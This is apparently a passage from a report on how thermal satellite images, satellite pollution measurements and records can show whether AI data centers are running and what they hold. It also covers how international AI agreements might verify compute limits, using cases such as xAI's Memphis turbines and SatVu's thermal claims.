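The critics have a strong point, because replacing a field with a roof warms the surface before any computers are running. An analyst trying to detect operation should therefore compare the finished building's surface temperature before and after the suspected start, rather than with that of the field it replaced.

Night images avoid direct sun, although concrete and asphalt can stay warm for hours after sunset. The World Meteorological Organization's *HOTSAT-2* entry lists the satellite as crossing the equator northward at 12:00 local time, so it should cross southward around midnight. It would therefore take daytime images when the sun is strongest and night images after several hours of cooling.

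Comparing the site with a nearby building that has a similar roof and a steady use, such as a warehouse, removes much of the remaining effect of the weather. Suppose the analyst has these two night images:

| | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller row at the data center | 14°C | 27°C | +13°C |
| Warehouse roof nearby | 12°C | 20°C | +8°C |
| Difference | 2°C | 7°C | +5°C |

The chillers warmed by 13°C, but the warehouse warmed by 8°C over the same period, so only 5°C of the chillers' warming remains to be explained. A single pair of images could still mislead if the wind was stronger on one of the nights. If the chillers are about 2°C warmer than the warehouse on several nights before a certain date and about 7°C warmer on several nights after it, the analyst has good evidence that the equipment came on.

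### A chiller row in a Landsat pixel

A Landsat thermal pixel, at 100 meters wide, covers 10,000 square meters.

Suppose a row has 20 chillers side by side, each 12 meters long and 2.5 meters wide, with gaps of 2.5 meters. These dimensions are assumptions, but they are plausible for a large unit. The row is just under 100 meters long, and the chillers themselves cover

20 × 12 × 2.5 = 600 square meters

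or 6 percent of one Landsat pixel. If they are 10°C warmer than the roof, they raise the average temperature of the pixel by about 0.6°C. If the edge between two pixels runs through the middle of the row, each one warms by only 0.3°C. At 2 megawatts per chiller, this row would be removing 40 megawatts of heat, yet a slightly dirtier roof could change the Landsat reading by as much. *HeatMat* (2026), which describes a simulator of heat in cities, attributes gaps between its simulated temperatures and Landsat's to missing corrections for the atmosphere and for emissivity.

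Each HotSat-2 pixel is 3.5 meters across and covers 12.25 square meters, so about 816 of them fit into one Landsat pixel. The same row of chillers, including the gaps between them, covers about 95 HotSat-2 pixels. Chillers fill roughly half of that area, so its average temperature is about 5°C above the roof's, more than eight times the signal in the Landsat pixel.

One chiller and the gap beside it take up only 5 meters, or 1.4 pixels. HotSat-2 should be able to tell a warm row from a cold one, and perhaps detect a row with only one half switched on, but it can't reliably show which of the 20 chillers are running.

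### What SatVu has published

In December 2025, SatVu released a 3.5-meter thermal image of a bitcoin mining company's data center in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). SatVu wrote that heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards made clear which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. That is plausible, since large equipment warms up under load. However, the announcement doesn't give temperatures, the image's date or the site's electricity use, so readers can't check the interpretation.

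SatVu described the image as "near-real-time." The company's first satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023, according to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*. If the image came from that satellite, it was about two years old when SatVu published it.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) makes much larger claims. It offers investors "go-live detection," with changes often visible days or weeks before public announcements, and describes monitoring that works around the clock in any weather. The weather claim is wrong because clouds block thermal images. SatVu had no working satellite when it published this in January. According to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*, HotSat-2 restored the company's ability to collect its own images more than two years after HotSat-1 failed.

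One scene covers 16 square kilometers, more than four times the area of the Abilene site, so image size is not a problem. Revisit frequency is the greater limit. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports up to 20 revisits a day, but that figure is for a future fleet.

SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents HotSat-2's first images, which show energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia. SatVu points out that it photographed the Cuban site, a refinery, on April 25, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. This suggests the satellite can record activity before an announcement. But SatVu published the image on May 7, ten days after the announcement, so it wasn't a public prediction that could have turned out wrong.

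No one appears to have published an independent test of satellite thermal readings against a data center's metered electrical load. Without one, outsiders can't say how often a warm chiller row means an operating hall, or how much the readings change when the load doubles. Such a test wouldn't be difficult to arrange. A site owner could supply hourly electricity figures for each hall, and analysts who hadn't seen them could try to rank the thermal images by load.

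The closest independent evaluation comes from nuclear sites. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes how imagery analysts and students combined thermal images with optical images and open sources, and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was now "likely operational." The summary gives no error rate and doesn't separate the contribution of the thermal images from that of the other sources. The result supports using thermal images as one clue about whether a site is on or off. It doesn't show whether they can distinguish a data center running at 40 percent of capacity from one running at 80 percent, which is harder.

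### The turbines in Memphis

The best-known thermal evidence about an AI data center came from an airplane. In 2024, the local utility could supply only about a third of the power xAI wanted for its first Memphis site, so the company brought in gas turbines. *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives a timeline of the dispute that followed. Its publisher, the Southern Environmental Law Center, is a party to the dispute and represents the NAACP, a civil rights group, in legal action against xAI.

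| Date | Evidence | Turbines |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | County's reply to a request for permits | None permitted |
| January 2025 | xAI's permit application | 15 requested |
| Early April 2025 | Photographs from an airplane | 35 present |
| April 24, 2025 | Thermal images from an airplane | More than 30 running |
| July 2, 2025 | County's decision | 15 permitted |
| October 19, 2025 | Satellite image | 12 visible |

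Accounts differ on how many turbines xAI was allowed to have in April 2025. The Federation of American Scientists writes that the company had been offered permits for 15 in 2024. In the law center's timeline, xAI only applied for those permits in January 2025 and received them in July. By that timeline, xAI had 35 turbines installed in April without a permit for any of them.

Memphis Mayor Paul Young then claimed that only 15 of the 35 turbines were in use. Counting turbines in photographs couldn't settle the matter, so the law center commissioned a thermal flight. Chow (2025) reports in *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* that 33 of the 35 were giving off heat, which is hard to reconcile with the mayor's earlier statement that the turbines were only a backup.

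The flight showed much less about how much electricity xAI was generating. The 35 turbines had a combined capacity of 421 megawatts, so 33 average ones could produce about 397 megawatts at full power. But they would also be hot at half power, and for a while after being switched off. Gas Outlook is right to say only that the heat suggests the turbines were in operation.

The law center says xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after the NAACP gave notice in June that it intended to sue. The 12 turbines in the October image are consistent with the limit of 15, but an optical image can't show how many were running.

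The same question arose at Southaven, Mississippi, where a separate gas plant supplies Colossus 2. Neighbors began complaining about turbine noise in November 2025, and the law center calls those complaints the first public sign that unpermitted turbines were running there. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* describes thermal drone footage from late January 2026 showing the turbines running. Whether they needed permits was in dispute, because Mississippi regulators had treated them as mobile equipment that didn't need an ordinary permit.

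### Measuring the exhaust from orbit

Gas turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can measure because it absorbs certain wavelengths of sunlight. The first results in Memphis were ambiguous. At *TIME*'s request, researchers at the University of Tennessee compared satellite data from before and after June 2024. Chow reports that average nitrogen dioxide rose by 3 percent, while peak levels rose by 79 percent around the data center and by 9 percent in the nearby neighborhood of Boxtown.

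A few unusual days can greatly change a peak, so the 79 percent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers also thought the increase probably came from both xAI and heavier use of the nearby Allen power plant. Batbaatar and colleagues, in *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, found no significant change in satellite measurements of fine particles. This doesn't contradict the Tennessee result, which was for a different pollutant, but it suggests that fine particles are a poor sign of whether turbines are running.

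The evidence from Southaven is much stronger. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over North America every daylight hour. Each pixel covers about 2 by 4.5 kilometers, far too coarse to show a turbine, so they had to combine many images:

1. They discarded cloudy images and those with wind below 3 meters per second.
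2. They rotated the remaining images so that the wind always blew in the same direction. Averaged over two weeks, the plumes lined up and much of the random noise canceled out.
3. They subtracted the average pattern from before the turbines arrived, which removed most of the pollution from the city.
4. They added up the nitrogen dioxide across the plume and multiplied it by the wind speed to estimate the emissions in kilograms per hour.
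5. They applied the method to seven power plants with meters in their smokestacks and used the comparison to correct their estimates.

The last step is the kind of test that thermal imaging of data centers lacks. The uncorrected estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, and without the stack meters, nobody would have known how large the correction should be.

Gauld and colleagues first detected a plume in December 2025, about a month after neighbors began complaining about the noise. They estimated emissions at 530 ± 220 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per hour. Emissions averaged 870 kilograms per hour after February 2026 and rose more slowly than the number of turbines, which the researchers take as a sign that only some of them were running at times.

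Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, tested whether the pollution near xAI's turbines could have come from somewhere else. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometers of the turbines rose by about 49 percent, compared with the same dates in the two previous years and with land 10 to 20 kilometers away. A second satellite instrument, TROPOMI, also recorded a rise, the most anomalous among 656 US urban locations. The increase extended downwind and grew as xAI added turbines. Two nearby power plants would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause it.

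Together, the two studies leave little doubt that the turbines were running, but their emissions estimates differ. Qiang and colleagues used the list of turbines and how often each one ran to calculate emissions of 216 kilograms per hour, about a quarter of the satellite estimate. The studies cover slightly different periods, but that is not enough to explain the gap.

The disagreement makes it hard to work out how much power the turbines produced. Nearly all the pollution came from turbines without *selective catalytic reduction*, equipment that removes most nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Qiang and colleagues estimate that these turbines emit 0.46 kilograms per megawatt-hour. At that rate, their own emissions total implies an average output of about 460 megawatts. The satellite total implies about 1,900 megawatts, which is roughly twice the average capacity of such turbines on the site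 at the time, so at least one of the estimates must be substantially wrong.

A site may be running even if no plume is detected. Mississippi's permit for 41 permanent turbines requires cleaner equipment, and Gauld and colleagues calculate that together they would emit about 47 kilograms per hour, too little for their method to detect. If xAI replaces the temporary turbines with these, the plume could disappear even as the data center uses more power. A site that runs on grid electricity has no turbine exhaust. TEMPO also needs sunlight, and cloudy areas appear as missing data, as NASA's *TEMPO* (2023) explains.

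### A few snapshots of a changing load

A single thermal image can show that equipment is powered, especially if an earlier image showed the same equipment cold. Because each image records only one moment, estimating average use takes many images, even if the analyst could read the exact load from each one.

Suppose a site uses 100 megawatts for 60 percent of the time and 40 megawatts for the rest, for an average of 76. An estimate of that average from five images taken at random times would have a margin of error of about 26 megawatts at 95 percent confidence. Fifty images would reduce the margin to about 8 megawatts. But if a third of passes are clear, fifty usable images require about 150 passes, and the operator may have installed more chips by then.

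Satellites don't pass at random times, so their images can give a biased estimate of a site's average power use. Suppose a data center that serves customers uses 84 megawatts at noon and 56 at midnight, with a daily average of 70. An analyst who relies on midnight images to avoid the sun's effects would estimate the average at 56 megawatts, 20 percent too low. More midnight images would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

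The share of time a site spends running is uncertain for the same reason. If 8 of 10 images show warm chillers, the true share could be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent, even if the images were independent and taken at random times. Images from the same week provide less information, because a site running on Monday is probably also running on Tuesday.

It is even harder to tell when a training run started. If the chillers are cold on June 1 and warm on June 20, the equipment came on sometime in those 19 days, but the heat may come from load banks or computers that technicians are testing. If the chips were already busy with other work, a training run can begin without a clear change in heat.

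Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would likely be difficult to classify what chips are doing from outside measurements such as power consumption. They assume a government is trying to deceive inspectors, so the task may be easier where nobody is hiding anything. But a thermal satellite provides only a few indirect readings a month, far fewer than a power meter, which can record every second. An analyst with only thermal images can report that a site was drawing power on certain dates, but should list the start of any training run as unknown.

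## Judging what a site is used for and what monitoring can support

Thermal images and exhaust measurements can show that a site is using power, but not what the power is for. The analyst still has to find out whether the computers run AI, whether they train models or serve users, who owns the chips, and which developer rents them. Images help a little with the first question and hardly at all with the others, so most of the answers come from documents, records and people.

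| Question | Evidence that can settle it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| AI or other computing? | Records of chip purchases, company filings, an inspection | Owners use the label "AI" loosely |
| Training or serving users? | Logs of the chips' work that an inspector can check | The operator has to cooperate, and a site can switch quickly |
| Whose chips? | Sales and customs records, serial numbers counted on site | Intermediaries can hide the real buyer |
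| Who rents them? | Contracts, stock market filings, interviews with staff | Contracts are often secret, and tenants can share a site |

### A bitcoin mine in Rockdale

SatVu's thermal image of Rockdale, Texas, shows the warm chillers and transformers of a bitcoin mine, where thousands of specialized computers repeat a calculation to earn new coins. The same equipment could easily belong to an AI data center. SatVu did not name the mine, but its description fits the one Riot Platforms runs there, which *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* puts at 700 megawatts. That is more than Colossus and less than Abilene, so an analyst who looked only at power would rank it among the largest AI sites. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* confirms that the image came from SatVu's first satellite, which has since failed, so the image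 was not current.

Mines of this kind are common. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US Energy Information Administration count of 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The largest have up to 500 megawatts. Rockdale's 700 megawatts is higher, perhaps because the mine has grown since the count or because the two sources measure capacity differently.

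Heat doesn't help distinguish AI data centers from cryptocurrency mines. Suppose an unlabeled site is in a region with three AI data centers for every mine of similar size, so the chance that it holds AI chips is 75 percent. Warm chillers are about equally likely at either kind of site, so seeing them in a thermal image leaves the chance at about 75 percent.

Backup generators are more informative, because a cryptocurrency mine loses only income in a power outage and so has less reason to install them. If 80 percent of mines and 5 percent of AI data centers had no generators, finding none would lower the chance that a site is used for AI from 75 to 16 percent. But some of the largest AI sites now install much less backup power. If 30 percent of AI data centers had no generators, finding none would lower the chance only to 53 percent. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody appears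 to have published the real ones.

Electricity records only partly help distinguish an AI data center from a bitcoin mine, because both draw a steady load. But a load that drops during price spikes suggests mining, because miners can switch off and AI operators are less likely to. Purchase records are better evidence, since bitcoin miners mostly use chips that can do nothing else.

Ordinary cloud computing is even harder to rule out, because the same companies build similar halls for it. Company statements are uncertain evidence of a hall's use. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data center projects outside the United States, warns that its sources have no common standard for describing a project as built for AI. One owner may use the term for a hall full of AI chips, and another for a hall where some could be installed later.

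### Training or serving users

Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one that runs hardware specialized for AI, and notes that developers may use such sites to experiment on, train and deploy models. Its list therefore doesn't separate training sites from others. It also groups buildings with a common operator or hardware owner, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network connects them. The network matters for training because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but the cables usually run underground or indoors, where satellites can't image them.

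Reliably judging what a site is used for requires access to it. Scher and Thiergart describe *compute accounting*, in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors rerun some of the listed jobs on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

That last step is demanding. A site with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of them, 360,000 are unaccounted for. Assuming each chip runs at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, that is enough for about 10²⁴ operations. One proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so a 5 percent gap in the register would be too large at this site.

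Scher and Thiergart also find it especially promising to limit what the site can do. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors would need physical access to check this, but not access to the operator's code.

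### Owner, operator and tenant

A permit often names a facility's owner, who may not own the chips inside. At Abilene, Crusoe developed the site, Oracle took over the finished buildings and OpenAI uses the computing. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* separates operators from sponsors, hardware providers and construction partners for the same reason. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a study of the industry by Pilz and Heim, distinguishes company-owned data centers from rented ones and treats the users of the computing as a separate topic.

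Sales records are the best public evidence of who owns chips, though they usually identify a company rather than a building. Customs records can add a location. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest looking for AI chip imports into a region that far exceed what its declared data centers need. Such an excess would show that some chips were undeclared, but investigators would still have to find them.

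The tenant is the hardest party to identify from outside. Anthropic's May 2026 agreement to rent all of Colossus changed who used about 220,000 chips but required no change to the roofs, chillers or substations. Epoch AI notes that analysts may also not know what share of a site a tenant uses. For Google's Omaha site, it lists the chip owner as Google and the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)." The "speculative" label helps readers see that the second entry is a guess.

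### The dispute over capacity

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pilz and Heim were discussing how to track the spread of computing power when they raised doubts about what images reveal about chips and power. The federation and Epoch AI use images mainly to follow construction and estimate capacity.

The two sides agree about chips. The federation recommends images for checking visible infrastructure "rather than for measuring compute or internal activities." Epoch AI's correction for Huawei's Wuhu site supports Pilz and Heim on this point, because it revised the assumed chips but barely changed the power estimate.

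Epoch AI and Pilz and Heim disagree mainly about power. Epoch AI has the better case, at least for peak capacity at sites with visible cooling, because an estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 is good enough to reject a greatly exaggerated claim, as at Colossus 2. But Pilz and Heim are right that an image doesn't show actual consumption.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the estimate is for. Suppose a site's cooling suggests 100 megawatts of IT power, with a likely range of 71 to 140. If the chips could be as old as those in Omaha's first building or as new as those in its third, each megawatt supports between 510 and 1,410 H100-equivalents, so the site could have from 36,000 to 197,000. A utility planning a power line can work with the power range, but a government checking a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents couldn't tell whether the site complies.

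### Satellites as a first filter

Most detailed proposals for international AI agreements include satellites. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six use satellite surveillance and seven use on-site inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites most useful as a "first filter" for facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, with other evidence to confirm what they find. In practice, such a filter could work like this:

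1. Each government declares its large data centers, with their locations and capacities.
2. A monitoring body compares the declarations with images. It looks for undeclared sites and for declared ones with too much cooling.
3. It asks the government to explain any mismatch and checks the answer against permits, power records and sharper images.
4. If doubts remain, it requests an inspection.

The more often a classifier flags buildings that aren't data centers, the more inspections are wasted. New START, the expired nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. If 9 percent of the flagged buildings were data centers, inspectors making 18 visits would find one or two on average. If half were, they would find nine.

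Three major studies of verification give satellites quite different weight. Wasil and colleagues are the most hopeful. They list remote sensing first among ten methods, partly because a government can use it without the other side's permission. They call infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, but their paper doesn't test this. It lists ways to defeat the method, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

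The second of these could work well. A river carrying 100 cubic meters of water per second would warm by only about 0.24°C if it absorbed 100 megawatts of heat and mixed fully. The water would be warmer near the outlet, but a builder could spread the discharge over several pipes. Such a faint signal would be hard to separate from ordinary variation in the water's temperature.

Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centers, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable than "hoping to detect secret data centers." Their main reasons are that a few companies make nearly all the chips, that hidden buildings may be hard to find, and that developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. A government could use this kind of training to spread a forbidden run over several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips, each too small to stand out.

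Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give satellites the smallest role. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, the chips' power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

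The paper mentions satellite images separately, as one of several "less robust" supplements. Heim co-wrote the paper, and this ranking fits his earlier doubts.

The approaches differ partly in timing. Governments could start using satellites and interviews now, while Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the chip-based layers until research has progressed substantially. Their scheme also has to establish that no one is hiding a data center, which a device attached to a known chip can't do. Satellites can help with this at large sites, but they aren't enough on their own.

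### Nuclear precedents

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, routinely uses satellite images. According to Wasil and colleagues, it uses them to evaluate what governments report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. This use is close to the filter described above. The agency's work also shows that an international body can employ its own image analysts, so smaller countries don't have to rely on the intelligence services of larger ones.

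Private groups can do some of the same work. Wasil and colleagues mention the Open Nuclear Network, which used commercial images to reveal new tunneling and drilling at China's Lop Nur test site. Digging and data center construction both leave marks outdoors that last for months.

In arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of checking compliance from a distance. Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar commitment for AI. The nuclear treaties went further and barred deliberate concealment that would impede those checks.

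A ban on concealment would be harder to write for data centers. Builders in the Gulf have good reasons to put substations indoors, and many chillers are indoors anyway. A treaty would need to define which covers are normal. It could let owners keep existing designs if they declare the equipment inside, and treat a new roof over outdoor cooling units as a reason to ask questions.

The first US–Soviet limits on long-range missiles, agreed in 1972, applied to launchers, which satellites could see. An AI agreement could similarly limit the megawatts of cooling at each site. This would be much easier to monitor than a limit on chips, but the limit would have to be lowered regularly as newer chips did more computing per megawatt.

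Some methods from arms control inspections could also apply to chips. The IAEA puts numbered seals on containers of nuclear material and checks them for tampering on later visits. Inspectors could count the chips in a rack and then seal it the same way. The START I treaty provided for continuous monitoring at certain facilities, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice when a member suspects a violation.

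### Thresholds far below what satellites can see

The usefulness of satellites depends heavily on where an agreement sets its limits. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare give numerical limits. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and others, 2025), would monitor any cluster with the computing power of 16 H100 chips. The other three are by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The last column shows how long a hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips, about the size at which satellite detection becomes doubtful, would take to complete a banned training run. These times are calculated for chips running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed.

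| Proposal | Smallest cluster it would monitor or license | Banned training run, in operations | Time needed by 10,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and others | 16 H100 chips | Above 10²⁴ | 35 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | Above 10²⁵ | 15 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | About 50 H100 chips | Above 10²⁷ | 4 years |
| Aguirre | About 500 H100 chips | Above 10²⁷ | 4 years |

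The figures of 50 and 500 chips come from dividing limits on operations per second by the H100's speed with 8-bit numbers. Wasil and colleagues put the training runs of the most powerful AI systems at about 10²⁵ operations in 2024. The thresholds for a ban therefore range from a tenth of that, in the strictest case, to 100 times that in the loosest.

Satellite monitoring suits a cap of 10²⁷ operations fairly well for now. A cheater with an undetected site of 10,000 H100s would need four years to reach the cap, which leaves time for someone to reveal the site or for a supplier's records to surface. That time will shrink as chips improve. With the chips that Epoch AI projects for Omaha's last building, a 10-megawatt site could reach 10²⁷ operations in under 10 months. If the cap were 10²⁴, the H100 site would reach it in a day and a half, and several much smaller sites could share the work.

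The 16-chip threshold is far too low to monitor by satellite. Sixteen H100s use about 16 kilowatts, or roughly a kilowatt each, and seven of Nvidia's newer B200 chips provide slightly more computing. Either set would fit in a small part of one rack in any office building. The proposal sets the threshold this low because it would also monitor training runs above 10²² operations, and 16 H100s could complete a run of that size in about nine days.

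Such a rule would need a system that follows the chips themselves:

- **A starting inventory.** Governments would declare their existing chips, and inspectors would count them and check the totals against sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain untraced, enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16.
- **Few storage places.** Scher and his co-authors would move chips into monitored facilities, the only one of the eight proposals to do so. Inspectors can watch a few hundred buildings much more easily than every server room in a country.
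- **Control of new chips.** Officials would register each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and delivery. This is more realistic than it sounds, because three companies make the advanced memory that AI chips need and only one makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.
- **Ways to catch leaks.** Customs checks, financial investigations and protected whistleblowers could reveal chips that had left the system.

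Chips could also help prove where they are. In one method, a chip answers signals from several servers at known locations. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a reply that returns within one millisecond must come from less than 150 kilometers away. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracts the chip's secret key could fake the reply from elsewhere, so the method depends on better protection against tampering.

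In such a system, satellites could still confirm that declared facilities exist and show when they expand. They could also help search for secret chip factories, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain larger and easier to detect than the data centers their chips would supply.

### Access to images

A monitoring body that buys commercial images depends on the companies that sell them and the governments that license those companies. Either could delay or withhold images of a sensitive area, and a buyer may not know whether an image is missing because of cloud, low demand or a decision not to sell.

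An agreement could reduce this dependence by guaranteeing inspectors a supply of images from several countries' satellites. The free Sentinel images are a partial fallback, since they can show that a large hall has appeared even if no one will sell a sharp image of its cooling equipment. Airplanes and drones give closer views, but a government can bar them from its airspace.

### A model finding

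Findings about data centers often don't separate observations from inferences. 404 Media quotes a note on Colossus 2 in which Epoch AI mentions turbines that "look connected up" and posts by Elon Musk, then concludes that 110,000 chips were operational. SpaceX later reported about the same number in its filing. But the satellite image supported only the part about the turbines, and a reader could easily think the chip count came from the image too.

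The table sets out a finding that an analyst could have written about the Ajman data center after the last image, based on the images and company announcements that the Federation of American Scientists collected.

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Is this an AI data center, and who will use it? |
| Seen | August 22, 2025, sharp image: metal supports on the main building, bare foundation at the eastern end. November 13, 2025, 10-meter image: roof well advanced. |
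| Reported by the owner | 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, optimized for AI. First phase due in December 2026. |
| Inferred | This is the data center Khazna announced (high confidence, because the place, size and dates match). Khazna intends it for AI (moderate confidence, from its own statements alone). |
| Date bracket | The roof reached the state seen in November between August 22 and November 13, 2025, a span of 83 days. The complete site will open after November 13; no end date yet. |
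| Rival explanations | The halls will hold AI chips, ordinary cloud servers or a mixture. |
| Observation that would decide | Delivery records that place AI chips at this site, or an inspector's count of the installed equipment. |
| Unknown | The number and owner of the chips, the tenant, and whether the site will train models or serve users. |

Another satellite image, if it were sharp and taken after the cooling equipment arrived, could test the claimed 100 megawatts. If it showed cooling for only 30 megawatts, the claim would look wrong even after doubling the estimate to allow for the model's worst error. But the image would not show which of the rival explanations is right, because 100 megawatts of cloud servers would need about as much cooling as 100 megawatts of AI chips.

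The US Commerce Department's decision in November 2025 to allow sales of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates makes it more plausible that the Ajman site is for AI, but the evidence is weak because the chips could go to any suitable data center in the country. A delivery record for this building would be much stronger evidence. With one, the analyst would be more confident that the site is for AI, but would still list the tenant as unknown until a contract or a credible witness identified one.
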